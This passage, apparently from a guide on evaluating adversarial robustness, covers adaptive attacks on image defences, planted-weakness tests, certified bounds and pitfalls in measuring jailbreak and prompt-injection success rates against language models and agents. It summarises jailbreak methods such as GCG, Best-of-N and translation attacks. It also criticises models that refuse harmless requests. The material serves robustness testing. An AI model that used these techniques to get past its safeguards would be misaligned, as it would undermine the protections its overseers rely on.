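| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Also averages the gradient over the random choices | 27.5% |
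| Also uses a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% |

The researchers improved the attack most by removing CrossMax from the copy of the defence they used to compute it. The resulting images also worked against the full defence, so CrossMax had only made existing adversarial examples harder to find. All of these techniques were already well known.

The defence's developers had also argued that its gradients looked meaningful. An attack that started with a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, as it does with many robust models. Zhang and colleagues found that this classifier had such gradients but was not very robust, so meaningful-looking gradients are poor evidence of robustness.

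Attacks can contain mistakes that make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of this re-evaluation made changes up to ten times larger than the threat model allowed, because each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and used a separate program to test them against the original data and defence.

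Attackers trained by reinforcement learning don't use the defended model's gradients, but they face a similar problem when a filter rejects every draft with the same message. The drafts all get the same score, so the attacker can't learn which ones came closer to succeeding. An evaluator can train the attacker against a copy of the system that reports a confidence score, then test the resulting attacks on the real system.

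### Planting an adversarial example

The undefended-model check has a limitation, because an attack can work on an ordinary model and still fail against a particular defence. Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test that keeps most of the defended model but guarantees that it has adversarial examples. For an image classifier, the test works as follows:

1. Take a test image and make many randomly altered copies. Some have changes well below the permitted limit, and others have changes exactly at the limit.
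2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended model except the last, and record the numbers that come out.
3. Use these numbers to train a new last layer that labels the original image and the slightly altered copies 0, and the copies at the limit 1. If the new layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original model's, since very large or small scores can defeat an attack.
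5. Run the original attack on this new classifier. It should find a permitted image with label 1, because the copies at the limit all have that label.
6. Repeat the test on other images and calculate how often the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%.

The evaluator also tries random changes, using about as many queries as the attack. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show that the attack is strong. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding more slightly altered copies or by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the copies at the limit. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that success rate fails the test.

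Defences that include a detector need two versions of the test. The attack must find an example that the detector accepts in the first version and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first version if the detector rarely rejects anything, but it should then fail the second.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which turned out to be flawed. The test flagged eleven of the evaluations. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the test led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two.

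One was a training method whose original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. Some of the network's layers had kept updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model's behaviour. After the researchers froze these layers and increased the attack's steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score, and the method's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other was a detector. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. A new attack that accounted for it scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

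The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed the model away from its predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

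A low score does not show how robust the model is. Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and the attack found 60% of the planted examples. AutoAttack had lowered accuracy by about 27 points. If the attack had also found 60% of the real adversarial examples, the true drop would have been about 45 points, leaving robust accuracy at 44%. Their stronger attack reduced it to 11%. Real adversarial examples can be much harder to find than planted ones, so even a perfect score does not prove that the attack is strong.

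Zimmermann and colleagues' test depends on a classifier's last layer, so it does not directly apply to a model that writes text. But Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing new attacks on deliberately broken models. An evaluator could train a copy of a language model to fail on one unusual kind of request, then see whether the attacker finds the weakness without being told about it. The evaluator should plant several weaknesses, some harder to find than others, because finding an obvious one is weak evidence that the attacker can find the rest.

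Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, also plant failures, but they do so to look for especially vulnerable inputs. They give a few training images wrong labels, train the network and then try to restore the correct labels by making small changes to the images. With 1% of the images mislabelled, the attack worked on 91.10% of the planted images that the adversarially trained network had learned, compared with 36.82% of ordinary images. Part of this gap is expected because they chose images near the boundary between two labels and taught the network answers that conflict with the rest of its training. The 91.10% therefore does not estimate the network's failure rate on ordinary images.

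### Measuring the attacker's effort

Many models will eventually fail under attack, so the effort needed to break them is a useful result. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) says that an evaluation must include the budget that an attacker who knows the defence needs to break it.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured this effort in working time. The researchers, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wanted a language model to continue short stories without injuring any characters. They trained a classifier to recognise injuries and used it to reject the continuations it flagged. An adversarial example was a continuation that contained an injury but that the classifier accepted.

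The researchers trained the classifier on three kinds of attack in turn: examples written by contractors, automatic paraphrases of those examples, and examples written with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers then measured how long contractors took on average to find a new failure.

| Method | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
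|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Ordinary test data did not show this improvement. Among 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries. Each version of the classifier missed only two or three of these, too few to show whether one version was better than another. All the versions also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

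Failures took longer to find after the training, but the gain was limited. At 26 minutes per failure, one contractor with the tool would still find about 18 in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 before. The times also depend on the people and their instructions. Contractors often wrote borderline examples, while the researchers used the tool to find more explicit injuries that the classifier missed.

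The team later said its first public account of the project was too positive. The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. In a further test, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a description of an obvious and extreme injury that the classifier accepted.

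The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise signs of the team's attack tools rather than injuries in general. If so, the doubled times overstate the classifier's robustness to other attackers. The researchers updated the model only once while collecting the final attacks, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. The researchers thought more frequent updates and training on more extreme examples might have worked better, and did not see the project as proof that adversarial training must fail.

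An evaluator who measures effort should include the time spent on failed attempts. Otherwise, a model that resists most attempts could look easy to break because the few that succeed are quick. In their main comparison, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total working time by the number of successes.

### Proofs of robustness

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every permitted change at once. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that the model gives the right answer under every such change. With R(θ) as the true robust accuracy, as before:

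$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;R(\theta)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Certified accuracy can underestimate a model's true robust accuracy because the proof method may fail on inputs that are robust. If certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are close, the evaluator knows the true robust accuracy almost exactly.

One way to prove a model is robust is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce. Suppose the correct label's lead over the only other label is 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible lead is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is above zero, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

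The method can be too cautious because it ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both equal x and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But if x can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up through the layers. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, which in practice means the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size.

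Melis and colleagues add that adversarially trained networks are usually difficult to verify. Developers can instead train a network to tighten its calculated bounds, but this often reduces clean accuracy. The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how large the difference can be on CIFAR10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
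| Highest accuracy under attack | 93.68% | 73.71% | Not listed |
| Trained for verification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The second network's true robust accuracy must lie between 32.24% and 32.64%. The first network is probably much more robust, but without a proof nobody can rule out a new attack that substantially lowers its measured accuracy. Researchers have certified higher accuracies than 32.24%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders in this setting. These methods limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

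Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of robustness usually cover only particular test images, not future ones, and apply only to the stated threat model. Rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can also break a guarantee that is correct on paper. In Jung and Szyller's tests of two certified defences, when a planted image had a guaranteed range, no attack succeeded within it, but these ranges were much smaller than those for ordinary images.

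No comparable proof exists for open-ended language tasks. A proof needs an exact list of permitted inputs and an exact definition of failure. Ziegler and colleagues had neither, since an attacker could write any story and people had to decide whether it contained an injury. Checking every input would be impractical even with a ten-word limit, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ combinations. Even if a method could calculate bounds for all of them, someone would still have to define "harmful" or "misleading" mathematically.

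Narrower guarantees are possible when the condition is exact, as with a software filter that looks for known secrets. But a proof that the filter removes a password in its original form would not cover a response that spells the password backwards or hints at it.

### Deciding when to stop

Unless a model is proven robust, a critic can always say that the evaluator should have tried another attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend imagining an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time it takes. If a developer had to defeat every attack such an adversary could devise, no evaluation would ever be complete.

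Some figures hold up after years of further attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR10 network, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for a network from the same paper. Evaluators can also make a more limited claim, that a particular attacker with a stated budget failed and was strong enough for the failure to be evidence of robustness. A critic can challenge that claim by finding a fault in the evaluation, without having to break the model.

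Zhang and colleagues think that breaking an image defence no longer usually requires a new idea. An evaluator needs to apply the known techniques carefully until the defence breaks or every attempt has failed. For a fresh attacker, a reasonable rule would be to stop when all of these conditions hold:

- The attacker breaks a similar undefended model and finds most of the weaknesses planted in a copy of the defended one.
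- Doubling the budget adds almost no successes, and several training runs give similar results.
- The evaluator has adapted the attacks that broke similar defences.
- A second attacker that works in a different way breaks few cases that the first one missed.
- The total effort is at least as great as a realistic attacker would spend.

The fourth condition requires substantially different attackers, since two versions of the same gradient attack tend to miss the same weaknesses. For a language model, human attackers are a good choice because groups of people have found attacks that automated search missed. If the second attacker breaks many new cases, there are probably more to find, and the evaluator should keep testing.

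The evaluator should set the budget and define "almost no successes" before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer who wants a good score may stop as soon as the results look favourable. The budget should also depend on the possible harm. A film-review classifier may need only a few days of testing, while an agent that can make payments should get much more.

If no attack succeeds, the evaluator can still only put an upper limit on the success rate, and that limit depends on the number of attempts. With no successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. This applies only to the same attacker working in the same way, so a new kind of attack or a change to the model is a reason to test again.

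## Reporting attack success rate with clean and robust accuracy

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a model resists attacks or that it does very little. A chatbot that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, because no jailbreak gets a harmful answer from it, but it is useless. A poor classifier can also have a low ASR, since it gives few correct answers for an attacker to change. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 50% and an ASR of 10% stays correct under attack on 45% of inputs. One with a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 35% stays correct on about 60%, so it is more robust despite its higher ASR.

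Many researchers still rely on ASR alone. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research published in May, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. Twenty judged attacks only by ASR, and only five measured whether a defence preserved performance on ordinary tasks. Xu, Hu and colleagues warn that a trivial defence can score as robust if its answers look safe but contain no information. ASR alone would also not reveal the harm done by PIGuard, the filter that nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed.

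How much clean accuracy a developer should give up depends on how the model will be used. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. Some defences reject suspicious-looking inputs, and a stricter threshold catches more attacks but rejects more harmless inputs. For these defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the results at every threshold (an ROC curve) instead of reporting one favourable point.

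### The formula and its denominator

Suppose a model gets C of N inputs right without an attack, and an attack then makes it fail on B of those C. Clean accuracy is C/N and ASR is B/C. The model still gets C − B inputs right, so:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{C-B}{N}=\frac{C}{N}\left(1-\frac{B}{C}\right)=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{ASR})$$

The formula holds only if ASR is measured over the inputs the model got right before the attack. If a model gets 920 of 1,000 inputs right and an attack breaks 230 of those, its robust accuracy is 690/1,000, or 69.0%. The table shows the results of putting other versions of ASR into the same formula.

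| What the ASR measures | ASR | Result of the formula | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken inputs as a share of those first right | 230/920 = 25.0% | 69.0% | Clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) |
| Broken inputs as a share of all inputs | 230/1,000 = 23.0% | 70.8% | Clean accuracy − ASR |
| All wrong answers under attack, as a share of all inputs | 310/1,000 = 31.0% | 63.5% | 1 − ASR |

All three versions describe the same model and the same attack. Carlini and colleagues mention another version, which counts an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's answer, even from wrong to right.

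Accuracy under attack can have the same problem. Athalye and colleagues note that the 32.8% originally reported for the random-resizing defence covers only images that the classifier first labelled correctly. If the defended classifier's clean accuracy were 78%, as it was for the undefended network in their tests, its robust accuracy over all images would be about 26%.

A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong answer, such as labelling a panda a gibbon. If the classifier labels the panda a bear instead, the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong, so the formula would overstate robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because some mistakes there hardly matter, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. They reported accuracy as well as ASR.

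Similarly, an agent may not follow a planted instruction but still be distracted by it and fail to finish the user's task. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks without an attack and the ASR is 10%. The formula gives 72% under attack, but if the injections also make the agent fail another tenth of those tasks without achieving the attacker's goal, the true figure is 64%. Evaluators can avoid this error by directly counting the tasks the agent completes correctly and safely under attack.

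### Scoring each input by its worst attack

When evaluators run several attacks, they can average over inputs for each attack and report the lowest result, or find the worst attack for each input and then average. Athalye and colleagues recommend the second method. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model is right after attack a on input x, and 0 otherwise. Then:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a} f(a(x))}_{\text{worst attack for each input}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x))}_{\text{worst attack overall}}$$

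The left-hand side is closer to the true robust accuracy because a real attacker can use a different attack on each input. The model gets 920 of the same 1,000 inputs right. Attack A breaks 184 of those 920 and attack B breaks 230, but 92 are included in both counts, so together the attacks break 184 + 230 − 92 = 322.

| Attack | Inputs broken | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 184 | 20.0% | 73.6% |
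| B | 230 | 25.0% | 69.0% |
| Either | 322 | 35.0% | 59.8% |

Reporting only the stronger attack would overstate robust accuracy by about nine points. A reader cannot calculate the combined robust accuracy from the separate figures, because it depends on how many inputs both attacks succeed on. It could be anywhere from 50.6%, if A and B never succeeded on the same input, to 69.0%, if B succeeded on every input that A did. The evaluator therefore has to save each attack's result for each input, not only the totals.

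Carlini and colleagues say that the figure for the worst single attack is often close to the figure for the worst attack per input. In the *MixAT* test, however, combining seven attacks made a large difference. Scoring each input by its worst attack also gives each defence a single figure, which avoids unhelpful comparisons where one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y. These figures are comparable only if both defences faced the same attacks under the same threat model.

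Different settings of one attack can also break different inputs. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined PAIR and a family of attacks that teach the target a made-up code. In both families, the most successful setting failed on some requests for which other settings worked. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses found with the most successful setting would miss those found only with other settings.

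Combining attacks also increases the attacker's budget. If A and B each had 100 attempts per input, the combined attack had 200, so part of the rise from 25% to 35% may come from the extra attempts. An evaluator can check this by running B alone with 200 attempts per input.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt on an input has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

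$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same model and attack can therefore have an attack success rate of 2% or 87%, depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published comparisons sometimes mix these two kinds of figure. One earlier study compared GCG, the attack that uses gradients to search for text, with a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings for generating answers. On a Llama 2 model, the reported ASRs were 31% for GCG and 89% for the other method. But the study generated only one answer per request for GCG. For the other method, it generated 392 and kept the one that looked most harmful. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance of success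 per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20% under most settings and changed only when the answers became very random. The chance that at least one of 49 answers succeeded rose substantially as the settings became more random. Most of the apparent advantage came from counting the best of many varied answers.

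They also asked Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The study that supplied the requests had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods on this model, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. Simple repetition did nearly as well as the best jailbreak, so an attack should have to beat the unmodified request repeated the same number of times. However, the 83% is a poor measure of danger because many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

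#### When some inputs are harder than others

As the calculation for GPT-5.6 showed, the result of repeated attempts depends on how evenly the successes are spread across inputs. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts, N, they show that:

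$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here ASR@N is the share of requests with at least one success in N attempts, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts raise ASR@N slowly. For example, α = 0.2 and β = 9.8 give an average chance of 2% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the ASR is about 39%, whereas it would be about 87% if every request had the same 2% chance.

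The number of attempts can change which of two attacks has the higher ASR. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher ASR than random changes to the text when each had one attempt, but a lower ASR when each had 15. A curve of ASR against the number of attempts would show both results.

Large budgets are expensive to test, so Feng and colleagues estimate them from small ones. They measure the ASR after n attempts, estimate α from the number of successes on each request, and calculate:

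$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or about 84%. In the reported experiments, such estimates were within two percentage points of the measured value on average, compared with about twelve for a simple baseline. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure.

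#### Counting only consistent successes

An evaluator can also count an input as broken only if every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this rule to measure how reliable a jailbreak is. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will almost certainly succeed, but all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time. One success is usually enough to matter to a developer worried about harm, so this rule would make the model look safer than it is.

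The strict rule helps show that an attack did not succeed by chance. Athalye and colleagues applied it to random resizing, requiring ten wrong answers out of ten, and their attack still broke the defence completely.

### Confidence intervals

An ASR measured on a sample also has random error. In the example with attacks A and B, 322 successes on 920 inputs give an ASR of 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 38%. With only 92 inputs and the same ASR, the interval would run from about 26% to 45%.

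If no attempt succeeds, the upper limit is the largest success rate, p, that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 1%. This limit applies only to the attacks that the evaluator sampled.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts on the same request tend to have similar results, so an evaluator can estimate the success rate on new requests more precisely from one attempt on each of 300 requests than from ten attempts on each of 30. In the second case, the evaluator should calculate the interval from the 30 requests rather than the 300 attempts.

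Training a new attacker adds another source of variation, which the interval for a single run leaves out. Tava's three attackers, for example, had very different success rates. An evaluator should therefore report the result for each training seed. Reporting the combined result for all seeds, with the total number of attempts, is also useful.

### Errors by automatic judges

A computer can check exactly whether a classifier chose the right label. Whether a long answer helps someone commit a crime is harder to decide, and evaluators usually leave the decision to another language model. Suppose the judge recognises a share t of the true successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the average measured ASR is:

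$$\text{measured ASR}=t\times\text{true ASR}+f\times(1-\text{true ASR})$$

In their example, two models have the same true attack success rate and the judge is equally accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 50% | 50% |
| True successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
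| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case, an earlier study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of answering safely for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. Evaluators therefore need to check the judge separately on each model and each type of attack.

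Repeated attempts make false alarms much more serious. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. The Best-of-N attack can try up to 10,000 random variations of a request, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many of its apparent successes were false alarms.

The paper compared four automatic judges with human labels on more than 6,000 answers and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people had labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than all answers.

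The paper corrects a measured ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If the measured ASR is 60% and people confirm 70% of the flagged answers as harmful, the corrected ASR is 42%. The correction does not count harmful answers that the judge missed, so people also need to read a sample of the answers marked safe.

#### One set of answers, several success rates

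Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) how repetition and the choice of judge together affect the measured success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and collected 100 answers to each, using the default randomness setting in Ollama, a program for running models. The table shows the share of requests with at least one answer judged a success.

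| Test for success | ASR |
|---|---|
| The answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| A trained classifier rates the answer as risky | 80% |
| The language model Qwen3 judges the answer specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | About 42% |

The phrase check gave an ASR of 100% partly because it accepted incoherent text that merely repeated words from the request. The other results suggest that having Llama 2 answer each request more than once did produce some real failures. When it answered only once, all three automatic tests gave an ASR of zero. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

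The choice of test also changed which attacks ranked highest. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, had the highest ASR of eight attacks under the phrase check (96.0%) and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). For one model, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Attack budgets had a similar effect. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time when it could generate up to 25 answers, while one that hides the request in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time with only one. When both could generate up to five answers, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also ran fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

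The study used three small models, did not repeat the whole experiment and did not formally check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But a 50-point gap between two tests is large enough that an attack success rate means little unless the evaluator describes the test.

### Unsafe answers without an attack

A model may answer some harmful requests even without a jailbreak. If it gives unsafe answers to 10% of plain requests and 12% of jailbroken ones, the jailbreaks account for at most a small part of the 12%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the rate of unsafe answers without an attack, using the same requests, settings and judge.

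*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026 by a consortium that develops shared AI tests, is built around this comparison. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then transformed by known jailbreak methods, and reported results for eleven methods. An automatic judge marked an answer unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it, with slightly different rules for some categories.

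The benchmark defines the resilience gap as the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share with one, which equals the increase in the share of unsafe answers under attack.

| Type of request | Unsafe without an attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
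| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All eleven types | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

Models refused plain requests about violent crimes and weapons most reliably, and the jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate most in those two categories. For privacy requests, the gap between the unsafe rates with and without an attack was less than three points, but the rate under attack was higher than in either of those categories. A small gap therefore does not mean that a model is safe, and an evaluator should report both rates as well as the gap.

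The rates for individual types come from small samples. Eight models answered 24 requests of each type, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is 3 of 192 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 4.5%. The requests were also not a random sample. Maple and colleagues kept only those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in an earlier test, then favoured those that most models answered safely.

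Three models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or misunderstood the disguised requests. The judge may also have misread their answers. The results do not show which explanation is right.

The judge's errors make all of these results less certain. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe model would then score about 38%, and the overall rates were only 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, because they came from jailbreak attempts and fewer of them may have been plain refusals. Evaluators therefore cannot use these error rates to correct the published rates. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the published rates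 as precise, and use them mainly to grade models relative to one another.

The benchmark also measures resistance to known attacks rather than to a determined attacker, because its methods do not adapt to the model's answers and each conversation has only one turn. The 18.65% is an average over methods, so the share of requests on which at least one method worked must be at least as high and is probably much higher. The most successful category, role-play and templates, averaged 35.7%.

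### Refusals of harmless requests

Neither the resilience gap nor the ASR measures whether a model still answers ordinary questions. Maple and colleagues recommend reading their scores alongside a measure of capability, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". For a jailbreak test, an evaluator can replace clean accuracy with both the share of harmless requests that the model answers usefully and the share of plain harmful requests that it answers unsafely.

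The harmless requests should include some in the same formats as the attacks, to show whether the model refuses based on format alone. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model to recognise the format of a jailbreak and refuse any request that uses it. Such a model would do well on the benchmark and on everyday questions, but might refuse a novelist's role-play or a programmer's encoded text.

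Xu and colleagues measure a defence's effect on ordinary tasks by subtracting the undefended model's score from the defended model's. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 10% and the score on ordinary tasks from 80% to 78%, many developers would accept it. Few would accept the same reduction in attack success rate if the score fell to 45%.

### A model results table

Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make claims specific enough for others to test, stating the accuracy, the permitted changes and the attacker's access. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully adapted attacks to a long one of near-identical attacks. They also advise comparing a new defence with the lowest accuracy anyone has found for an older one. If the older defence's developers reported 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

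The table below applies this advice to an imaginary email agent tested on 1,000 tasks. The agent completes 920 of them correctly when it is not attacked. An attack breaks a task if the agent obeys a planted instruction or no longer completes the task correctly, so the formula for robust accuracy holds. Attack A from the earlier example is now the attacker used during training, run again on the finished agent, and attack B is a fresh attacker. The fixed set breaks 46 tasks, and A or B also breaks each of them.

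Each adaptive attacker has 100 attempts per task, 20 for each of five seeds, and a task counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The fresh attacker's training queries appear separately. A fuller report would add the results for each seed, the judge's error rates and the time and computation needed to break the agent.

A developer who published only the fixed-set result would report 87.4% robust accuracy. The fresh attacker lowers this to 69.0%, and counting the worst attack on each task lowers it to 59.8%.

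| Test | Attacker's access | Budget per task | Seeds | Judge | ASR (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 1 run | 1 | Automatic check | Not applicable | 92.0% (clean) |
| Fixed adversarial test set | None; attacks replayed unchanged | 1 attempt | 1 | Automatic check, successes read by a person | 5.0% (3.8–6.6%) | 87.4% |
| Training-time attacker, run again | Agent's responses | 100 attempts | 5 | Same | 20.0% (17.5–22.7%) | 73.6% |
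| Fresh attacker | Agent's responses | 100 attempts, after 40,000 training queries in total | 5 | Same | 25.0% (22.3–27.9%) | 69.0% |
| Worst result for each task | As above | 201 attempts, plus the training queries | As above | Same | 35.0% (32.0–38.1%) | 59.8% |
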